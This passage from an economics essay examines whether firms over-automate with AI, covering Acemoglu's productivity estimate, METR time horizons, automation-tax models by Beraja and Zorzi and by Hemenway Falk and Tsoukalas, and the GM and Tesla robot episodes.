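He summarised the calculation for Fortune (2024). AI would meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, and would make businesses about 14% more productive at those tasks. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a rise of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year, in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The ten-task example used the same method to get 6% from a 60% saving on a tenth of costs.

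Critics mostly objected to what Acemoglu left out of his estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, criticizes him for excluding gains from better science because they might take more than ten years to arrive. Noahpinion quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who found it strange that the headline estimate included nothing for useful new tasks, since Acemoglu's earlier work treats them as a major source of growth.

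Two years later, the calculation's inputs matter at least as much as what it leaves out. If AI affected 20% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same calculation would give 6%, about nine times his forecast.

### What AI can do in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

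A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI can replace someone for three working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the comparison is with a person new to the project, and that most jobs are messier than the tests and involve dealing with other people. Fithian (2026) also estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he calculates that the projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

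Models also remain weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

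Whether a success rate of 41% saves money depends on what it costs to have a person check the AI's work. Suppose a freelancer charges 1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs 20 and checking it costs 50. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs 1,045, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 7% the two options cost the same, and just above that the AI is so-so because it saves very little. At 41.3% the average cost is 657, a saving of about a third. But if checking costs 400, because someone has to go through the whole project in detail, the average cost at the same success rate is 1,007, slightly more than the freelancer charges.

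AI that improves this quickly may be so-so for only a few months in any one use. But the cost of checking its work doesn't necessarily fall as its success rate rises, so some uses could stay so-so for much longer.

### From more code to more software

A company can also do one part of a job much faster and gain little overall. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

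Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced up to 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues think human work slows the later stages, because people still have to review the changes and decide what to publish. If writing code takes 40 of the 100 hours behind a release, making that step instant still leaves 60 hours of work, so output can rise by at most two-thirds.

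They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and its measure of quality is indirect.

A 30% rise in releases is still a large effect for a technology that its critics expected to be mediocre. It also isn't evidence of so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. The study measures what developers produce with AI, but not how many lose their jobs to it.

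### Which uses of AI look so-so?

Automation with AI no longer looks so-so for writing code to a clear specification, or for other work that a computer or a person can check quickly. AI is often better and much faster at this work than the people it replaces. At the other extreme, AI isn't yet good enough to save money on tasks such as designing a useful experiment, so a company that replaces people on those tasks is making a mistake at its own expense.

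The uses that still look so-so are in between. A customer service chatbot may handle simple questions well and send harder ones to a person. But if it keeps customers from reaching a person, the company saves a salary partly by wasting their time. Using AI to draft reports or contracts may also be so-so when an expert has to check every line, because the company pays for most of the work twice.

Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% of tasks in ten years now looks much too low. His forecast for total productivity runs until about 2034, however, and AI getting better at single tasks doesn't guarantee that output will improve as much. Even AI that is far better than so-so is good for workers only if enough tasks are left for people to do. In the firm with ten tasks, one excellent machine led to more jobs because the other nine tasks still needed people. If AI took over nine of the ten, sales could triple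 and the firm would still need only 30 of its 100 workers.

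## Which harms to workers do firms leave out of account?

If AI leaves a firm with work for only 30 of its 100 employees, the other 70 have to look for new jobs. In an ideal market they would soon find ones at about the same pay, and they could live on savings or loans until then. In practice, workers often can't do either, and some lose jobs that paid far more than they can earn anywhere else. A firm has little reason to count these losses when it decides what to automate.

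### Workers who can't wait

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two problems: displaced workers take a long time to find new work, and they can't borrow enough while they look.

A hypothetical bookkeeper earns 100 a year until software takes over her work. She earns 60 this year while she retrains, and expects to earn 90 a year after that. She would like to borrow against next year's pay, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. She is so short of money that she would give up 1.50 next year to have 1 now. The firm's shareholders, who have savings, would give up only 1.02.

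Automation costs money early, when the firm pays for it and displaced workers are between jobs. More of the gains come later, as those workers move to jobs where they produce more. Suppose that waiting a year to install the software would give the bookkeeper and the shareholders 5 more each to spend this year and 5.50 less each next year. The shareholders value that 5.50 at 5.39 today, so waiting would leave them 0.39 worse off. The bookkeeper values it at only 3.67 today, so she would be 1.33 better off. The firm discounts the future as its shareholders do, so it doesn't wait. If it did, the bookkeeper could pay the shareholders 0.50 next year and everyone would be better off.

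This harm reaches the worker through her wage, so it is a pecuniary externality. It causes inefficiency here because people can't all borrow and lend at the same interest rate, as they could in an ideal market.

The argument holds only if the bookkeeper both takes time to find a new job and cannot borrow freely in the meantime. If she found the job at 90 immediately, she would be permanently poorer but would have no reason to borrow. If she could borrow freely, she could spread the loss over many years. In either case the firm's timing would be efficient, although the government might still want to help her.

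In the model, the government can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. It does this by taxing automation and also slowing their movement into other occupations, which protects the wages of people already there. The tax alone would help some workers and hurt others. Either way, the tax should be temporary, because the problem disappears once workers have settled into new jobs.

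### A small gain from slowing down

To estimate the best tax, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed model to the US economy from 1980, when about 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, about 10% of workers change occupation each year. Those who do are out of work for nearly four months on average, and their first move permanently lowers their productivity by 18%. Unemployment benefits replace 40% of their pay. Workers can save but not borrow, and about a third have almost no savings they can draw on.

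Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation at a rate that starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. For workers in automated occupations, this is equivalent to a 0.80% increase in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. These results assume a government that cares only about efficiency, and one that also wanted to reduce inequality would have more reason to slow automation.

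The gain, about 0.2%, is small for such a large delay. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft put it at about 4%. Changing the assumptions in the published version gives gains of between 0.19% and 0.29%.

It is hard to say whether the gain would be larger for AI. The model matches how quickly the pay gap between routine and other work has widened since 1980, and Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the gap opened faster. But they also point out that language-based AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. The argument would apply equally to a company that moved its factory abroad.

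### Jobs that pay above the next best option

A second harm is the loss of rents, the amount by which workers' wages exceed their next best option. Workers lose these no matter how long they are out of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms first automate the jobs with the highest rents.

Suppose two workers could each earn 100 elsewhere, but the firm pays one of them 100 and the other 135. If a machine could do either job for 110, the firm would replace only the second worker. Automation therefore tends to eliminate jobs with high rents, even if inventors don't target those jobs.

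The wage of 135 reflects Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that the average rent is 35%. They also assume that automation reduces the cost of a task by 30%, so a machine that replaces this worker costs 94.50 and saves the firm 40.50. But 35 of that saving is a transfer from the worker, so society gains only 5.50.

By this simple calculation, the worker's loss cancels 86% of the firm's saving. The full estimate, which includes effects across the whole economy, is 90%. Lower costs raised American productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but moving people out of high-rent jobs lowered it by 2.7%. The average machine in the example is still worth buying, because it costs less than the 100 the worker could produce elsewhere. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the machines were wasteful.

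Nobody records rents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of them. For one test, they divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education. If automation eliminates high-rent jobs, the lowest earners in an exposed group should lose less than those above them because they had no rents to lose. The very highest earners may also lose less if machines can't do their jobs. Wages followed this pattern, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group.

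They then checked whether exposed workers had moved out of jobs that seemed to pay rents. The signs they used included unusually high pay compared with similar people, large pay cuts after a layoff and low quit rates. Low quit rates help rule out the possibility that these jobs paid well because they were dangerous or unpleasant, since people have less reason to stay in such jobs. Estimates of the rent ranged from about 20% to 45%.

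The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the rent. With a rent of 20%, the losses cancel 60% of the productivity gain, and with a rent of 50%, automation makes the economy less productive. The conclusion depends just as much on the 30% saving, an estimate for industrial robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo apply to all automation for lack of better data. If machines cut costs by 50%, the firm in the example would save 67.50, and the worker's loss would cancel only about half of that. Lost rents would matter much less for AI that does a task at a small fraction of the cost of a person.

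### Employers' power and crowded retraining

Firms may also automate too much because they have power over wages. Suppose a firm pays ten people 20 an hour and has to offer 21 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the eleventh worker costs it 31 an hour, which is 21 in wages plus a raise of 1 for each of the other ten. The firm will instead buy a machine that costs 25 an hour, even though someone would do the work for 21. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this power over wages encourages excessive automation much as rents do.

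But employers with this power also keep wages low, which makes machines less attractive. In Balmaceda's model in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power* (2025), firms automate less as their power grows, but still more than is efficient. A tax can correct this, though it lowers the wages of those who keep their jobs. Balmaceda finds that companies that install robots are less common in parts of the US where a few employers do most of the hiring. He finds a similar pattern across countries, but it becomes too weak to be conclusive once he accounts for national income. This is some evidence that employers' power discourages automation, but it doesn't show whether firms automate too much.

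Displaced workers can also get in each other's way. If retraining programmes can take only so many people at a time, each layoff makes the queue longer for everyone else. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models automation that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The share of the workforce displaced each year peaks at

*s* × *k* / 4

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines eventually take over and *k* is the speed of adoption. If *s* is 20%, doubling *k* from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1% of the workforce a year to 2%, although the same number of people lose their jobs in the end. With a longer queue, more of them give up and leave the labour force for good. Those who remain may eventually earn more because there are fewer of them, so rising wages could hide the damage.

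Levy Yeyati finds that firms adopt AI faster than is best for society. The size of the problem depends on two strong assumptions: that people who give up never come back, and that faster adoption brings the gains forward without making them larger in the long run.

### Slower automation or better insurance?

Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that their case for slowing automation would disappear if the government could give displaced workers enough money when they needed it. They doubt that it can, because it would have to know which workers automation had displaced and when, and the taxes to pay for the support could leave other workers short of money.

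They also compare the automation tax with wage supplements for displaced workers. To help these workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give each about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in total. Other workers could contribute about $4,600 each before they were worse off than under the tax, which would leave the government about $923 billion short. The existing American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade would cost $27.6 billion on the same basis. The comparison doesn't rule out a better kind of insurance than wage supplements. In the 2022 draft, a single payment of $10,000 achieved less than slowing automation, because it did little for people who were still short of money years later. Combining payments with the tax achieved large gains.

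Officials would also struggle to decide which machines to tax, as critics of the automation tax warned, but governments can slow automation without a new tax. Those that already subsidise investment could temporarily reduce the subsidy, as South Korea did when it cut its tax credits for automation. Insurance can support people who lose their jobs without anyone having to establish the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends stronger support for people who lose their jobs for any reason. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that very large job losses would also require other policies.

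Public insurance doesn't solve the problem of rents. If the government pays the worker who earned 135 the full 35 she loses, she is no worse off, but the firm still spends 110 on a machine to replace someone who could produce only 100 elsewhere. If the firm has to pay her the 35 as severance instead, that machine would cost it 145, so it would keep her. It would still buy the machine that costs 94.50. The severance pay would both insure the worker and act as a Pigouvian tax. Beraja and Zorzi mention it as an alternative to taxing automation, though a firm that expects to owe severance may hire fewer people.

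The best remedy for crowding may be more retraining places. Levy Yeyati finds that a country that can retrain more people should let firms adopt AI faster, so improving retraining and slowing adoption are partial substitutes.

### Is technology the real problem?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, thinks the debate about AI distracts from the main cause of workers' difficulties. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the institute, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth since 1979 on weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet most workers got healthy raises because unemployment was low. They want the government to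 strengthen unions and social insurance and keep unemployment low, with few policies aimed at AI itself. In a webinar in May, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its level of alarm about AI as "pretty low".

This history is good evidence that rapid technological progress doesn't have to hurt workers. It is weaker evidence about excessive automation, because Bivens and Zipperer measure technology by productivity growth. By that measure, a period with a lot of so-so automation could look like one with little technological change. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. The two explanations overlap, because a worker's rent may come from a union contract and the firm may buy a machine to avoid paying that rent.

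Giving workers more bargaining power could therefore increase or reduce excessive automation. A further raise makes machines more attractive if workers already earn more than their next best option, but it can make machines less attractive if the employer is holding wages down. For example, if the firm with ten workers had to pay everyone at least 21, hiring an eleventh would cost it 21 instead of 31, so it would no longer buy the machine that costs 25.

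Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes combining bargaining power with insurance by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring them into contact with more workers. Bivens and Zipperer support negotiating over AI in individual workplaces. If a union can bargain over machines as well as wages, it can accept lower pay to keep jobs worth keeping, or agree to the machines in return for a share of the savings.

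## Can firms automate past the point that suits firms themselves?

The harms in the last section fell on workers, while the firms' owners gained. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competition can make firms automate so much that the owners lose too. In the first section's example of ten identical firms and a single task, a firm that lays off workers also leaves its rivals with fewer customers. The full model has many tasks, some harder to automate than others, and gives a formula for how much firms will automate.

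### Two firms and the fiftieth task

Suppose each firm in a market has 100 tasks and pays a worker 1 for each. AI can do any of them for 0.30, which saves 0.70. The firm also has to fit the AI into its operations, which gets harder with each task it automates, costing 0.01 for the first, 0.02 for the second, and so on up to 1 for the last.

Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay through new jobs or benefits, so each loses 0.70. They would have spent half of that on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' total sales by 0.35, and the firms share that loss equally.

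Suppose there are two firms, and one is considering automating its fiftieth task. It would save 0.70, spend 0.50 on integration and lose 0.175 in sales. That leaves a gain of 0.025, so it automates the task. The other firm loses 0.175, so together they are 0.15 worse off.

In general, let *s* be the saving per task, *l* the sales lost per task, *k* the integration cost of the last task and *N* the number of firms. Each firm keeps automating until the next task's integration cost equals the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. The share of its tasks that it automates is

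(*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales and automate only

(*s* − *l*) / *k*

With *s* = 0.70, *l* = 0.35 and *k* = 1, the firms as a group do best at 35% automation. The table shows what they actually choose. Profits are in the same units as the wage, so a firm's original wage bill is 100.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income (100 before) |
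|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 66.5% | +1.2 | 53.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51 |

With very many firms, automating no longer raises profits. Each firm saves 49 on wages but spends 24.5 on integration and loses 24.5 in sales.

A monopolist doesn't over-automate by this standard because, with no rivals, it bears all the lost sales itself. A mining company that owned the only shop in town would take into account the groceries its laid-off miners stopped buying, but not the income they lost. Even at 35%, workers lose about a quarter of their income, and a planner who gave their income the same weight as profits would automate nothing in this example.

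### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose the two firms understand all this and agree to stop at 35%, which would earn each of them 6.1. If one of them breaks the agreement and goes to 52.5%, it earns 7.7 and the other earns 3.1. If both break it, each earns 4.6. Whatever the other firm does, a firm earns about 1.5 more by breaking the agreement.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly even though both would be better off if neither did. A rival's layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm itself does, so they don't change which tasks are worth automating. Each firm can predict the outcome perfectly and still go ahead. (Firms can also misjudge their own interest, but then better information would help.)

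An agreement among only some firms would help less than one among all of them. If five of ten firms coordinated, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks while the other five stayed at 66.5%. Each member would also be tempted to leave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily check how much their rivals have automated, and that automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a rival that cheats wouldn't undo the damage. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on, restated in the language of conventional economics.

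Other assumptions lead to a different kind of trap. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models automation as a coordination game, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects other firms to do. The title refers to an older theory that poor countries stay poor because nobody builds a factory when its customers would be the workers of other factories that nobody has built. Firms may automate only because they expect others to, so changing their expectations could be enough to stop them. But talk may not help if firms can revise their decisions quickly while conditions keep shifting. In that case, firms in the model end up making whichever choice is better for a firm that thinks its rivals are equally likely to automate or not.

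### The tax and its rivals

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose. The tax is *l* × (1 − 1/*N*), or 0.175 with two firms and almost 0.35 with very many. It wouldn't have to be exactly the right size to help. With very many firms, a tax of half the right size would reduce automation from 70% to 52.5%, and if the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal payments, they would get three-quarters of the possible profit gain.

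The model also shows why some popular alternatives do less:

- **Universal basic income**, if the government pays the same amount to everyone, raises every firm's sales whatever it automates. The fiftieth task is exactly as profitable as before.
- **A tax on profits** takes the same percentage of whatever the firm earns, so the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it.
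- **Profit-sharing** returns some of the money to people who spend it in the market. But even if ten firms gave workers all of their profits, they would still automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%.
- **Lower wages** make automation less attractive. If the wage fell to 0.80, very many firms would automate 50% of their tasks, when 22% would be best for them as a group. The excess disappears completely only when the wage falls to 0.30, the price of the AI.

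Retraining is more promising because it reduces *l* itself. If displaced workers recovered all their lost income, firms would lose no sales and there would be no excess automation.

In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that wage adjustment, free entry of new firms, profit-sharing, basic income, retraining and bargaining cannot eliminate excess automation, and that "only a Pigouvian automation tax can". By August, the abstract that Ganz quotes no longer included "only", though it still said that the other remedies cannot eliminate the excess. A revised version of the paper also limits the claim to markets with many firms that can't observe each other's automation, and where displaced workers don't recover all their income.

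Even if only a tax could remove all of the excess automation, a retraining programme that removed most of it might be better if the tax drove firms to move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax could have this effect.

The case for the tax also applies only to a middle stage, when AI is cheap but still hard to integrate. If *k* in the example fell from 1 to 0.35, replacing every worker would maximize profits even for firms deciding together. Judged by joint profits, a tax would then have no excess automation to correct. Workers would still have lost their wages, and for this case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

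Before that stage, better AI can make the excess larger. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates also takes sales from its rivals, so each firm automates more than it would just to save on wages. When all firms do this, none gains market share. A fall in the price of AI doesn't enlarge the excess, because it raises both formulas by the same amount. Customers also gain from the extra output, but the model's measure of welfare leaves this out because it counts only money.

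### Does the spending disappear?

An old objection to arguments like this is Say's law, which holds that producing something also creates the income needed to buy it, so an economy as a whole can't run short of customers.

When the firm automates its fiftieth task, the wage of 1 it used to pay the worker goes to other people. An AI company gets 0.30, the people who integrate the system get 0.50, and the owner keeps 0.20. If they all spent half of their share in this market, as the worker did, total sales wouldn't fall, but in the basic model they spend none of it there.

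Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners already have the ordinary goods they want, so extra income goes into luxuries, savings and assets. A company that makes cheap furniture can't quickly switch to yachts, because its factories, brand and staff are suited to furniture. This plausibly explains why some firms would suffer, but it doesn't show that the economy as a whole has lost spending. If owners buy more yachts, boatbuilders gain customers as furniture makers lose them. One extension of the model lets owners spend some of their profits in the market, but it also leaves out what the AI company and the integrators do with their money.

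The size of the excess also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Few people spend half their pay on the products of their own industry. If call-centre workers spent 2% of their pay on the services of companies that run call centres, *l* would be only 0.014, and the excess would be at most 1.4 percentage points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in all the others, so looking at a single market understates the problem. But if the market is the whole economy, it also includes the yachts, and spending falls only if people save the money and nobody else borrows and spends it.

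### Falling prices

In the basic model, firms produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. The revenue that firms lose is therefore money that their customers save.

This makes it a pecuniary externality, like the refinery's effect on fuel prices in the first section, so the owners' loss alone doesn't show that society has lost anything. If workers were the only customers, they would buy the same total number of these goods as before, although those who lost their jobs would buy fewer and the rest would buy more. Workers would still be worse off, because their lower income would buy less of everything else.

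Prices often don't fall this smoothly. If a restaurant loses customers, it may keep its menu prices and send a cook home. The restaurant then makes fewer meals as well as less money, and the cook has less to spend elsewhere. This would strengthen the argument, but including it requires a model in which prices are slow to change.

### What central banks can do

Suppose the owners save the extra money. More saving tends to lower interest rates, which makes it cheaper to build a house or expand a factory. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate. Investment then replaces the lost spending, and displaced workers may find jobs in construction or in making equipment.

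Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection when interest rates can fall far enough and everyone can borrow. They agree that the lost sales are then merely pecuniary and don't justify a tax. But they argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already close to zero, as American rates were for years after the 2008 financial crisis, because the central bank can't cut them much further. They say it is also real when displaced workers can't borrow against their future pay, a condition that is also central to Beraja and Zorzi's argument.

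In March, they wrote that the effect persists even if people can borrow freely. In their later account, this is true only when interest rates are stuck. The model's formulas don't include saving, investment or interest rates, so the reply is an informal argument rather than a result derived from the model. They acknowledge this and are working on a fuller model of the whole economy.

If interest rates were stuck near zero, basic income would also look better than it does in the model. It wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate, but it could replace the missing spending that firms' profits depend on.

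### How much income do displaced workers recover?

The results are very sensitive to the assumption that displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay. The studies behind the tax model in the second section found lasting earnings losses of 5% to 25%, so workers eventually recover 75% to 95%. If they recover 80%, each automated task reduces sales by 0.10 instead of 0.35. In a market with very many firms, firms would still automate 70% of their tasks, but the best choice for them as a group would now be 60%. They would lose less than 3% of the possible profit gain, instead of all of it.

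A figure of 30% is more realistic for the first months after a layoff, when people live on benefits or odd jobs. The trap is therefore most plausible if AI displaces many people at once and new jobs come slowly. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, such as building data centres, the effect would reverse. Each firm's layoffs would bring its rivals more customers, and firms would automate too little.

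AI could lead to either outcome. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over office and other cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises US unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

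Output in the extreme scenario still grows by 15% a year, so a model can combine mass layoffs with a boom as long as someone buys what the economy produces. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose typical answers fit a middle scenario in which cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030 and GDP rises by 8%. With job losses that small, most firms would have little trouble finding customers.

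### Layoffs so far

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas started from cases such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. They also cite reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and named AI as a main reason in over half the cases, mostly in customer support, operations and middle management.

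That total is small for the US economy. If 100,000 people who each earned $100,000 a year never worked again, they would lose $10 billion a year in pay, or roughly 0.05% of what American households spend.

The reasons companies give for layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. Others may replace people with AI without saying so, or stop hiring.

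Profits would be a better test. Most models predict that cost-cutting technology will raise profits, at least for a while. If the trap were operating, profits would fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They acknowledge that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show, and describe the trap as a weakness in how markets work, not as a crisis already under way.

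## Why have firms automated at their own expense?

In the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, every firm can predict the outcome and automates anyway. Firms also automate too much because they misjudge what a machine will cost or what it can do. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2018 made this mistake, automating more than was profitable for them. More recently, a few companies have cut customer service staff because of AI and then hired people back.

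### General Motors and its robots

When Roger Smith became chairman of GM in 1981, Japanese companies were selling Americans small, reliable cars that GM couldn't match on price. Smith blamed labour costs and wanted to cut them with robots. The Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of his plan, which also covered new car models, at $40–45 billion, or 14 times Ford's annual pre-tax earnings. GM's spending on new technology and automation rose from $6 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1985. Smith told the union that every extra dollar it asked for in wages made another thousand robots look practical. If those wages were above what workers could earn elsewhere, some of the robots might have been wasteful for society even if they had worked.

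Many of GM's machines didn't work properly. Its showpiece was a new luxury-car plant at Hamtramck in Detroit, which opened in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that the plant would eventually have 260 robots and 4,500 workers and build 60 cars an hour. In IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, the analyst Maryann Keller recounts seeing painting robots spray each other instead of the cars. The line stopped for hours while technicians fixed the software, and faulty computer instructions put body parts on the wrong cars. A student project at the University of Texas at Austin, drawing on a 1991 article in The Economist, adds that the monitoring system produced more data than workers had time to read. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity.

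In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that GM's new factories in and near Detroit employed more people and were less productive than many older ones run by its American rivals. Smith conceded that the software had been a problem. GM also dropped a plan to build its next family cars on computer-guided carriers and returned to an ordinary assembly line.

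GM's reports showed in 1985 that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. A year later, its finance chief pointed out that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend by 1989 would have bought both Toyota and Nissan. GM's share of the American market fell from 48% to 36% while Smith was in charge, although robots were only one reason. Some figures that critics use exaggerate the failure. GM built 11.7 cars per employee in 1986 and Toyota built 57.7, but GM made more than two-thirds of its own parts, so it needed more people for each car.

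### The plant with fewer robots

GM's best American plant at the time, NUMMI, had relatively little new technology. NUMMI was a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, in a factory GM had closed in 1982. The factory reopened under Toyota's managers with a workforce that was 80% former GM employees.

Researchers at MIT worked out how to compare it fairly with other plants. They counted the hours of work behind each car, including the hours of technicians and office staff, and adjusted for the size of the car, its optional equipment and how much of the welding the plant did itself. For quality, they used a survey of people who had owned their cars for three months and counted only the defects that an assembly plant can cause, such as leaks and bad paint. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, give these results for 1986 and 1987:

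| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Parts kept in stock | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

The table shows how much a company could gain without many robots. NUMMI and Takaoka used what the researchers called lean production, in which a plant keeps few spare parts and relies on teams of workers to find the cause of each defect and fix it. The comparison doesn't prove that robots failed, although people often cite it as proof. Framingham was an old Massachusetts plant with fewer welding and painting robots than Takaoka, and it was the worst American-owned plant in the survey.

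In their later survey of plants around the world, Womack and colleagues found that plants with more automation generally needed fewer hours per car, and that automation explained about a third of the differences between plants. But the most efficient plant in the world, in Japan, had automated only 34% of its assembly steps, while the most automated plant in Europe, at 48%, needed 70% more work to build the same car. Their explanation was that a badly organised plant adds about as many technicians and service workers as it removes assemblers, and then loses production whenever the complicated machines break down.

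John Paul MacDuffie ran the survey with John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI himself. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, sorted 62 plants by how much they automated and how they organised work:

| | Traditional mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
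| More automation | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

More automation went with fewer hours and fewer defects in both columns, so robots seem to have helped even in traditional plants. But the study measured hours, not costs. Suppose an hour of work costs $25. The extra machines save 11 hours a car, or $275, in a traditional plant and 13 hours, or $325, in a lean one. If the machines cost $300 a car, the traditional plant loses money on them and the lean plant makes money, even though both look more productive.

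The comparison is also between different plants, not the same plant before and after it bought robots, and very few plants combined lean production with little automation. MacDuffie and Pil (1995), in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, defend the focus on hours by arguing that companies' financial records differ too much to compare. This is reasonable, but it means the study can't identify which plants had spent too much on machines.

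### Tesla's "production hell"

NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the factory. In 2017 Tesla began making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, at the factory and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, boasted that robots would give Tesla an advantage over older carmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*.

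Tesla missed that target and then a lower one of 2,500 cars a week by the end of March 2018, when it made about 2,000. In April, Musk agreed in a CBS interview that the robots had sometimes slowed production. The NZ Herald reported that he described a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that Tesla had removed because it didn't work. He then wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his. According to *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018), he was turning back to people to end months of what he called "production hell".

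That spring, Tesla put up a large tent beside the factory and built another assembly line in it, with far more manual work. In the last week of June, the company made 5,031 Model 3s.

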